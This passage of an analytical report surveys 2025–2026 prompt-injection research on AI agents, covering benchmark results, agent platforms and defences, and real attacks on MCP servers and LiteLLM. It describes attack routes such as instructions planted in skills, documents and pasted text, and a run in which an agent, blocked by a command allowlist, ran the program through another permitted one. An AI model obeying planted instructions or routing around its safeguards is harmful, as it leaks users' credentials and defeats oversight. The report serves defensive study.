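| Older benchmark, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | | 63.0% |
| IPI with 28 scenarios, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | | 5.5% | |
| | Opus 5 | 0.2% | | 2.0% | |
| IPI with 37 scenarios, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | |

The single-attempt success rates of 4.7% and 0.1%, measured ten months apart, come from different tests, so they don't show how far the rate fell. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use tools, whereas IPI also covers coding and control of a computer screen. The choice of test makes a large difference. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of attempts on the older benchmark but only 0.5% in the competition, where the total includes every clumsy first try.

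Opus 5 didn't become easier to hijack between July and September either. Its hijacking rate within fifteen attempts more than doubled, but the two tests were different. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some requests in the September test went to an older model, for reasons explained below.

Comparisons within one version of the test are more reliable. The rate at which attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. These rates are based on very few successful attacks, and Fable 5.1 failed only five times in about 7,100 runs. Indirect evidence also suggests progress since Opus 4.5. Anthropic stopped reporting the older benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer showed differences between them.

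Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The company then announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the results for Fable 5.1 no longer describe its newest model.

### What repeated attempts achieve

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% of the time within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some scenarios must have withstood repeated attacks.

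Suppose every attack fails in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the measured rates. Real scenarios probably vary more gradually in difficulty, but repeated attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded less often than independent attempts would. In the July test, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give 38% within fifteen independent attempts. The measured rate was 20%.

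The pattern affects when an attacker should switch targets. If attempts are independent, the next is as likely to succeed as the first, so an attacker who found one attempt worthwhile has no reason to stop. If some targets are persistently resistant, each failure makes it more likely that the attacker has picked one of them. Under the simple assumption above, that probability rises from 37% before any attempts to 56% after ten failures and 86% after thirty. An attacker who understands this will switch to another target fairly early after repeated failures.

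Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is compatible with the benchmark results because participants could switch to other scenarios, and each new attack that worked counted, even in a scenario they had already beaten. The steady rate suggests that participants did not run out of working attacks during the competition, though a small number of skilled people may have produced many of them.

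Repeated attempts also succeed more often than a single one when the attacker reuses the same text, because a model can respond differently to the same input. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the American standards agency NIST, ran attacks with five different goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so these rates are out of date.

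The average hid large differences between the five goals. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked and would do serious damage. Getting it through the much longer sequence of stealing files, deleting them and sending a ransom demand rarely worked. A falling average could therefore reflect progress on the less harmful attacks.

### Differences between settings

A model's resistance to hijacking can depend on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had all failed. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios, and if these tests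 did too, a single scenario would change either figure by about seven percentage points.

The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in July, with the models reasoning before they acted. Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its own attacks, carried out the coding and screen tests. Professional testers wrote the attacks for the browser test. The safeguards filter the content the agent reads and, in the browser test, the actions it takes.

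| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Computer screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.08% | 0% |

Without safeguards, the rate fell by about 90% in all three settings, but not steadily. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in the coding setting than Opus 4.6 had, although Gray Swan may have changed the attacker in between. The blogger thezvi also noticed this in *Claude Opus 4.8* and suspected that Anthropic had removed some training against prompt injection because that training made the model less honest.

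More capable models are not always harder to hijack. In July, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 within fifteen attempts 2.6% of the time on the IPI benchmark, compared with 5.9% for the less capable Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. A company that chose a browsing model by its IPI score would have picked the one that was much easier to hijack in the browser test.

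A model's settings also affect how easily it can be hijacked. In September, attacks in the screen test hijacked Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts when it reasoned first and in 3.57% when it didn't. Anthropic's July card had reported 0.39% without reasoning, but Gray Swan later found that the model had been reasoning in those runs too. A developer who relied on the July figure and turned reasoning off to save money would have faced a hijacking rate about nine times higher than expected.

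Opus 5.5 has a different weak point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies these as instructions in text that users paste in themselves. For example, an employee might paste a supplier's email into the chat and ask for a summary without noticing a command in it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers need to address.

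Attackers could plausibly move to hiding instructions in text that users paste. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, which the model should normally obey, and the input filters Anthropic describes inspect what tools return. But the attacker has to get a person to copy the text, so this method would probably reach fewer victims than a web page that agents open by themselves.

### Differences between models

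In the July test, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts ranged from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for Luna, the least robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Sol, the most capable of the three, was at 20.0%, almost the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. The lowest rate for any other developer's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. By September, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was at 9.2% on the newer version of the test, while most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%.

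TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.6 was good at resisting attacks sent directly in the chat, but it failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

Anthropic published the comparison and helped Gray Swan build the benchmark, so it has an interest in the result. The organisers also give each developer the attacks on its own models. If developers train on those attacks, their newer models may improve more on the benchmark than against unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI and Meta took part on the same terms, and Claude ran without its injection filters while the other companies' models may have had theirs. The ranking of the models is therefore probably right, though the gaps between them may be inaccurate.

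An attacker who doesn't care which agents they hijack can exploit these differences without doing anything new. Text planted on a public web page reaches agents that run on many models, and it works more often on the weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. Hardening one model protects its users but leaves the attacker most of the original opportunity, much as London's thieves could still steal plenty of older cars after new ones came with steering locks.

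Weaker models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports this improvement in Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for quick, repetitive work. Budget models matter for displacement because companies may choose them for agents that process large amounts of text from strangers.

### How developers achieved this

Part of the improvement comes from training. Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8 even with the extra filters switched off, so the model itself must have changed. Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions until it usually treats them as information and continues the user's task.

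Anthropic also uses separate classifiers that sort content into safe and suspicious. One type checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Another checks each action before the model takes it and blocks those that seem dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes comparable layers at Microsoft, including one that marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it and one that controls where information may flow.

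With both classifiers on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was more optimistic than that result justifies. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval, roughly 3 ÷ 129). The result also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

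One safeguard can also weaken another. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to stop users from getting help with hacking. When it flags a request to Fable 5.1, the system passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 9.3% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

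The handover also explains why Opus 5's rate in the coding test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, so a measure against misuse had in effect moved some agents back to a weaker model. Sonnet 5, which had no such fallback in this test, stayed at about 0.3%. The handover made no noticeable difference on the IPI benchmark. Anthropic is working on the interaction between the classifiers.

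### Attackers who adapt to the model

Known attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted earlier attacks much better than the version before it, but CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks specifically for it and tested them on tasks not used during development. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one.

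Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade had a similar effect in 2026. Gray Swan trained it longer and on more varied attacks, then gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in September when the models reasoned first.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
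| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The stronger attacker beat Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, while the earlier attacker did so in 27. The other 13 scenarios had therefore resisted only the attacks that the earlier attacker could produce.

Some of these successes were again against Opus 4.8, which had replaced a newer model for those requests. That was true of every success recorded against Fable 5.1, which resisted all 2,826 attempts that reached it. But the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so this isn't a clean test of Fable 5.1. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, some attacks also succeeded against the models themselves.

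Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. But real attackers may not need to know the details of a company's agent. Attacks that CAISI wrote for an office environment also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

Model hardening therefore probably deters some attackers more than others. Someone who copies known attacks now has little chance against the best models and good reason to look elsewhere. A group with the skill and money to develop attacks for one model may still find planting text worthwhile, especially where there are no filters. Car immobilisers in the Netherlands may have had a similar effect, since they seemed to discourage joyriders more than professional thieves.

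Even agents that people use for security work can still be hijacked. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check a stranger's code for security problems, a task both companies' customers might well give them. Instructions planted in the code led the agent to run the attacker's program on the user's computer, and the existing safeguards didn't prevent it.

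AI Now blames the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, and concludes that developers can't fix this in the model itself. A demonstration like this shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would work, and the test results show that training can make hijacking much rarer. Even a low success rate may be too high, though, when an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI Now advises against using any agent that reads untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems.

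## SafeClawArena: the same attacks on fifteen pairs of model and agent platform

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on each of three agent platforms, making 15 pairs. An agent platform is ready-made scaffolding that can work with models from different companies. They ran the 406 attacks in their benchmark, SafeClawArena, which appeared in June 2026. Varying only the model would not have shown how much protection comes from the software around it.

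One platform was OpenClaw, the open-source agent with hundreds of published security advisories. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version, runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw is a slimmed-down variant with more defences, including a sandbox and checks on skills, saved memory and output.

The attacks target four parts of the agent. In 100 supply-chain tasks, the agent has a malicious skill installed. In 60 persistent-state tasks, the attacker tries to plant an instruction in the agent's memory or change its settings, so that the effect lasts into later conversations. Another 146 tasks test whether the agent leaks passwords or keys, for example into an email or a log file. The last 100 tasks place prompt injections in documents that the user asks the agent to read.

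Each task ran in a fresh copy of the platform, with fake passwords and access keys among the user's files. Each fake credential contained a unique marker that a program could search for in the agent's replies, messages, memory and logs. For most prompt injections, the program instead checked whether the agent had followed the document's instructions over the user's.

### A more robust model on the same platform

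On OpenClaw, 69.7% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 21.9% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Part of the agent | Tasks | Successes, GPT-5.4 | Successes, Opus 4.6 | Share of successes, GPT-5.4 | Share of successes, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 100 | 77 | 54 | 27% | 61% |
| Persistent state | 60 | 46 | 6 | 16% | 7% |
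| Data crossing boundaries | 146 | 99 | 12 | 35% | 13% |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 61 | 17 | 22% | 19% |
| Total | 406 | 283 | 89 | 100% | 100% |

The supply chain's share of successful attacks more than doubled, even though the number of successful supply-chain attacks fell by 30%. The share rose because successes in the other three categories fell further, by between 72% and 88%. Both models faced the same 406 attacks, so attackers had not moved to malicious skills, but a company that saw only the successful attacks might conclude that they had.

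The shares also depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote. With twice as many supply-chain tasks and the same success rates, the supply chain's share would have been 43% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Opus 4.6.

Counts of successful attacks are better evidence than shares, but a falling count doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose real attackers responded to the more robust model by making 140 supply-chain attempts instead of 100. At a success rate of 54%, they would succeed about 76 times, one fewer than before. Detecting the shift would also require knowing how many attempts had failed.

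The fall from 77 to 54 resembles a diffusion of benefits, because a more robust model also stopped some attacks that entered through the scaffolding. Many of the malicious skills worked only if the model followed their written instructions, so the fall didn't depend on what attackers believed.

One skill in the benchmark included a claim that an earlier security audit had authorised the agent to display passwords. Opus 4.6 identified this as a trick and refused, while GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini 3 Flash complied on the same platform.

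The next table uses the figures for NemoClaw to break down the supply-chain attacks. Its first row is the published total minus the other two rows.

| Supply-chain attack on NemoClaw | Tasks | Successes, GPT-5.4 | Successes, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions in a skill | 60 | 48 | 11 |
| A harmful script that the user asks the agent to run | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| A plug-in that the gateway loads when it starts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

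The more robust model, Opus 4.6, did better only against attacks that used written instructions. It did worse against harmful scripts, which Niu and colleagues attribute to its being better at following instructions, since the user had asked it to run the script. Resistance to planted instructions doesn't help when the instruction comes from the user, though a model can still block such an attack by recognizing the danger.

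### Attacks that never reach the model

The plug-in attacks are the benchmark's clearest example of attacks that bypass the model. Some skills include code that runs as part of the gateway from startup. In these tasks, the code searches the user's files for credentials and copies them before the model receives any text. All 20 attacks succeeded with all five models on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw.

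Malicious plug-ins all failed on SeClaw with every model, because SeClaw doesn't load plug-ins that come with skills. *SafeClawBench*, another version of the benchmark, with 436 tasks, reports a 100% success rate for malicious plug-ins regardless of the model.

These results show that model hardening has a limit. Even if a model blocked every other attack, those 20 would still succeed on OpenClaw, and all successful attacks there would then come through the supply chain. The results come from many runs but test only one mechanism, so they don't show that every attack on scaffolding would succeed.

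### A better-protected platform

Moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to SeClaw reduced successful attacks from 283 to 89. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw produced the same reduction. The other models benefited less from the move to SeClaw, as the following counts show.

| Model | Successes on OpenClaw | Successes on SeClaw | Change in supply chain | Change in the other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
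| GPT-5.4 | 283 | 89 | −53 | −141 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 273 | 120 | −54 | −99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 237 | 212 | −40 | +15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 202 | −33 | +31 |
| Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | −36 | +32 |

Changing both the model and the platform stopped few more attacks than changing only one. Either change alone left 31% of the original 283 successful attacks. If the two changes had worked independently, together they would have left about 10%, or 28, but 85 attacks still succeeded against Opus 4.6 on SeClaw.

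SafeClawArena runs every attack, whether or not an attacker would find it worthwhile, so it can't measure the extra benefit of attackers giving up when neither route is worth the effort.

Niu and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as already near a floor of about 22%, where hardening the platform gains almost nothing. But the kinds of attack that worked changed considerably, with 36 fewer supply-chain successes and 32 more in the other categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same pattern, with success rates rising from 58% to 71% for prompt injection and from 53.3% to 61.7% for persistent state.

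SeClaw blocked some attacks and made the models more vulnerable to others. This was not displacement, because the benchmark has no attackers who could change their plans, although similar crime figures would suggest that about nine tenths of the blocked attacks had reappeared elsewhere.

### Why some attacks worked better on SeClaw

Niu and colleagues give an example of how this can happen, in which a leak "moved rather than disappeared". On OpenClaw, the model writes notifications as free text and can leave out a password. SeClaw replaces the free text with a form that has required fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been leaving out credentials on OpenClaw, but it entered the real values in SeClaw's form. GPT-5.4 had been leaking credentials in free text, so it benefited from the change.

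This explanation fits leaked credentials better than prompt injection. In 80 of the 100 prompt injection tasks, the attacker aims to change what the agent does, such as making it report that a rejected paper was accepted. A form that requires a password wouldn't make those attacks more likely to succeed. Niu and colleagues also suggest that SeClaw's instructions give some models too little guidance, which could explain the rest, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

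Some of the increases may be chance. Successful persistent-state attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32 on OpenClaw to 37 on SeClaw, but there were only 24 on NemoClaw, a larger difference even though NemoClaw differs little from OpenClaw. The rise of 13 in prompt injections is harder to attribute to chance, although it is only about twice the standard error, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

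The severity of the leaks also matters. The benchmark gives each task a security score, where 1 means that nothing leaked and a leaked database password counts as worse than a leaked messaging token. For Opus 4.6, the number of successful attacks involving data crossing boundaries rose from 12 to 25 on SeClaw, but the average security score improved from 0.67 to 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had more successful attacks on SeClaw, and its score improved from 0.58 to 0.78. SeClaw therefore looks better for both models when leaks are weighted by severity.

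Logging is another defence with side effects. SeClaw records more of what the agent does, which helps investigators but can also preserve any password the agent handled. An ordinary request to read the log can then expose the password. On these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on the same platform, because the outcome depended on whether the model removed the credentials itself.

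### What users give up

SeClaw's advantage comes partly from offering fewer features. Its users can't install skills that include plug-ins, which made the 20 plug-in attacks impossible. They also have fewer settings to change, which made six of the ten attacks on settings impossible. In total, 26 of the 406 tasks could not succeed on SeClaw.

Leaving those tasks out changes the comparison for some models. On the remaining 380, the success rate against GPT-5.4 still falls, from 68% or 69% on OpenClaw to 23% on SeClaw. But it rises from 17% or 18% to 22% against Opus 4.6, and from 47% or 48% to 53% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The OpenClaw figures are approximate because the paper doesn't give the results of the six excluded attacks on settings.) Apart from removing features, SeClaw therefore helped the GPT models but not Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

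Some of SeClaw's active defences had very little effect. On the attacks each defence should have stopped, averaged over the five models, protection for saved memory reduced the success rate by about one percentage point and the filter for incoming content reduced it by six points. Restrictions on what skills may do reduced it by 28 points. These figures compare whole platforms, which also differ in how they receive requests and when they clear earlier text, so they don't isolate the effect of each defence.

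In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated such effects by switching protections on or off one at a time. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding agents and measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agents completed legitimate work.

| Setting | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Legitimate work without it | Legitimate work with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
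| Acting without asking for approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Blocking network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Allowing only listed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Blocking listed dangerous commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |

The percentages are shares of individual checks passed, and each setting had its own tasks, so the rows aren't a ranking of defences. Blocking network access stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented agents from downloading software they needed. Blocking dangerous commands improved the agents' legitimate work, because some attacks had spoiled it by inserting secret keys into reports.

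The list of permitted commands had a different weakness. In one run, the agent was blocked from running a malicious program but later ran it through another program on the list. The agent changed its method while trying to finish its task, without any new action by an attacker.

A protection can also interfere too much with normal use to leave on. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a study of four models on a live copy of OpenClaw, reports that protecting the agent's files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also prevented legitimate updates. In the same study, attacks on the agent's skills and tools still succeeded 63.8% of the time under the best of the other defences.

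### Do other benchmarks find the same interaction?

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 attack scenarios three times each on OpenClaw and two other open-source agent platforms, Nanobot and Hermes. The table gives the attack success rates for the four models tested on all three platforms.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
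| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models on Nanobot, but on OpenClaw attacks succeeded against it more often than against MiniMax M3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one scenario, GLM-5.2 gave away new credentials on OpenClaw but refused the same request on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues think the platforms differ in how they tell the model where text came from and what it has permission to do, but caution that individual runs can't establish the cause.

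Switching platforms can even help one model and hurt another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, scored eight models on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, recognition of attacks and useful work. Switching from OpenClaw to Hermes raised GLM-5's score from 62.3 to 71.7 but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 59.0 to 43.8.

The platform can also change which attack route works best against the same model. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions planted in skills, emails and web pages. On OpenClaw, skills were the most successful route at 55%, ahead of emails at 45%. On Nanobot, emails succeeded 62.5% of the time and skills 50%.

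Overall attack success rates in *SafeClawArena* varied less between platforms than between models. Rates for Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 40.0% on OpenClaw to 48.6% on Nanobot, while rates for five models on OpenClaw ranged from 40.0% to 75.0%. The platform made much more difference in *HarnessRisk*, so there is no general answer to whether the model or the platform matters more.

### Open routes and attackers' choices

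All of these benchmarks measure which attack routes are open, not which ones attackers choose. They estimate the probability of success in the earlier payoff formula, but not the cost of an attack or its value to the attacker.

Li and colleagues found that, averaged over 12 models on OpenClaw, attacks in outside content such as web pages led to an unsafe result 9% of the time, compared with 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for malicious skills. The tests of memory and skills begin after the attacker has contaminated the memory or got the skill onto the agent, so the higher rates don't establish that an attacker would do better by switching from web pages to skills. If only one malicious skill in ten reached a user, a 62% success rate would amount to about 6% per attempt, which is less than the 9% for outside content that always arrives.

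The effort needed to adapt an attack also differs between routes. SafeClawArena uses fixed attacks and simulated email and document services. Prompt injection succeeded against Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw 17% of the time, but that rate could rise considerably if the attacker had practised beforehand, as Gray Swan's attackers did. The plug-in attacks already succeed every time on OpenClaw, and an attacker wouldn't have to revise them when the user switches to a more robust model.

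## Real attacks on agent software, 2025–2026

Researchers run honeypots, decoy systems put online to record which routes attackers choose and what they do. Real customers have no reason to connect to one, so nearly every visitor is scanning the internet or looking for something to steal. In 2025, decoys imitating MCP servers drew only routine scanning. By the summer of 2026, attackers were breaking into such decoys, and into real companies' agent software, to get access keys and computing power.

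### Decoy servers

In 2025 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, put three kinds of decoy MCP server online. One was open to anyone, one required an access key, and one imitated a developer's server with a key that GreyNoise had deliberately exposed. Scanners found every decoy within days, but they sent the same probes that reach any machine on the internet, and nobody tried an attack specific to MCP.

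GreyNoise concluded that attackers had noticed MCP servers but were not yet pursuing them. The experiment could have missed some attacks because none of the decoys involved MCP server code published on GitHub, according to the blog post *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (November 2025). Criminals later used GitHub to distribute fake MCP servers.

That winter, other AI servers were already under heavy attack. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their decoys over 40 days in December and January. Some came from a criminal marketplace that sold access to other people's AI models. A separate campaign was looking for MCP servers, and by late January it made up 60% of the traffic, according to *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (mrdecentralize, 2026). If different people ran the two campaigns, the change in shares may mean only that a second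 group had started scanning, rather than that attackers had shifted from models to agent software.

A later decoy did record attacks on MCP itself. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises the results from an MCP server that researchers ran without a login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 operators exploited it. These 24 ran 628 shell commands, read 255 files and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Nineteen were hunting for credentials, and four tried to escape the server's isolated environment. Attackers later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models.

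The number of tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but the number of attackers may not have risen as much. The 24 operators averaged 47 calls each, and two or three automated attackers could have made most of the additional calls.

Anyone who can reach an open MCP server can call its tools directly, so the attacks on this decoy bypassed the model. Attackers also look for configuration files that coding agents leave behind. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, advises administrators to check their web servers for these files and their logs for MCP requests.

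### Flaws in gateways and frameworks

Gateways gave attackers more to steal than an MCP server alone did. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. In April 2026 the security company Sysdig detected attackers exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM's database queries about 36 hours after the public advisory, and the attackers targeted the stored keys first.

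Attackers reacted even faster to another serious LiteLLM flaw. Decoys run by the security company Zenity received hundreds of attempts to exploit the flaw on the day the developers released a fix, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). Attackers kept probing for weeks afterward.

Two more LiteLLM flaws involved its MCP functions. One allowed an attacker to run commands through a feature for testing new MCP connections. The other was in a login check that let requests in when it failed to verify them. In June 2026, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added the first flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added the second on 2 September. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) treats the September entry as the catalogue's first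 MCP flaw, although the June entry also involved MCP.

CISA had already added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, to the catalogue in May 2025. An entry confirms that someone has exploited the flaw, but it does not show how many organisations were affected.

In August 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which describes what attackers did once inside Wiz's decoys. Some installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker. Others took the master key from a running LiteLLM gateway and checked which companies' models it could reach. On a Langflow decoy, one attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Anthropic's coding agent, where an administrator might overlook it. These attackers knew the software well, though many wanted only to mine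 cryptocurrency.

The same month, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins:

- On a LiteLLM gateway, attackers copied model keys from the running program and its database, arranged lasting access and prepared the server for cryptocurrency mining. Their scripts also removed rival miners.
- On RAGFlow, which lets a model search an organisation's documents, they altered the program so that it would send them any model key that a user entered later. They installed no miner.
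- On Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they mined cryptocurrency and collected secrets from other programs on the same machine.

All three attacks bypassed the model. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered through exposed parts of the software, although it could not identify the exact flaw in RAGFlow.

Cyber Security News says these cases show attackers shifting their interest towards AI infrastructure but making money in a familiar way. The second claim has better support, because three break-ins from one summer, with no earlier period for comparison, can't establish a shift.

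### Prompt injection against agent frameworks

Attackers also kept trying to fool the model. Wiz reports prompt injection against decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build or run agents. The injected text told the agent to run a command that would contact the attacker's server, so the attacker would know the agent had obeyed even without seeing its reply. Successful attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner, as others had done through the flaw in LiteLLM.

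Wiz did not capture the text of these prompts, but inferred them from the commands that ran and from published examples of similar attacks. Some of the commands may have run without any model being fooled, especially on Node-RED, a general automation tool that can run commands by itself.

Other intruders wanted to use the agent for their own attacks. In October 2026 Sekoia, a French security company, described an attacker who stole credentials from a decoy Flowise server and then tried to use its AI agent to help attack other targets. Expert Insights reports that Zenity saw an intruder install an AI tool for finding security flaws and aim it at a real online shop. Resistance to planted instructions is little help here, because the intruder has taken the place of the legitimate user.

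### Poisoned releases and fake add-ons

An attacker can also tamper with software before the victim installs it. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, these versions contained a program that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from 2,500 organisations. Attackers may have used credentials from far fewer organisations.

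A second poisoned release followed on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake in May, when a file in a public repository revealed the master key to an experimental agent platform that LiteLLM used internally. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account.

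The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker stole more credentials and used them to publish the malicious release. The release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and container versions remained available for almost an hour longer. Wang reports that the attacker searched the company's other systems mainly for keys to AI models.

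Some add-ons are malicious from the start. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub, advertised as a way for Claude and other agents to check a user's reward points at cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers installed one program that stole data and another that tampered with the clipboard, where people often copy the address for a payment. This happened before the agent made its first tool call (The Hacker News, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users*, 2026), so neither a robust model nor asking the user to approve each tool call gave any protection.

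The thieves' 23 cryptocurrency wallets had received about $49,900 since February, or roughly $5,000 a month, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). Some of the money may have come from other projects, because the same operation had 36 repositories online.

The malicious stock-price skill for OpenClaw worked differently because it needed the model to pass on false advice. In both cases, the attacker first has to put the add-on where users will see it, which seems easy. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 public MCP servers and found no sign that marketplaces had vetted them. Some listings relied on expired web domains.

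### Break-ins at Mittwald and Chainstack

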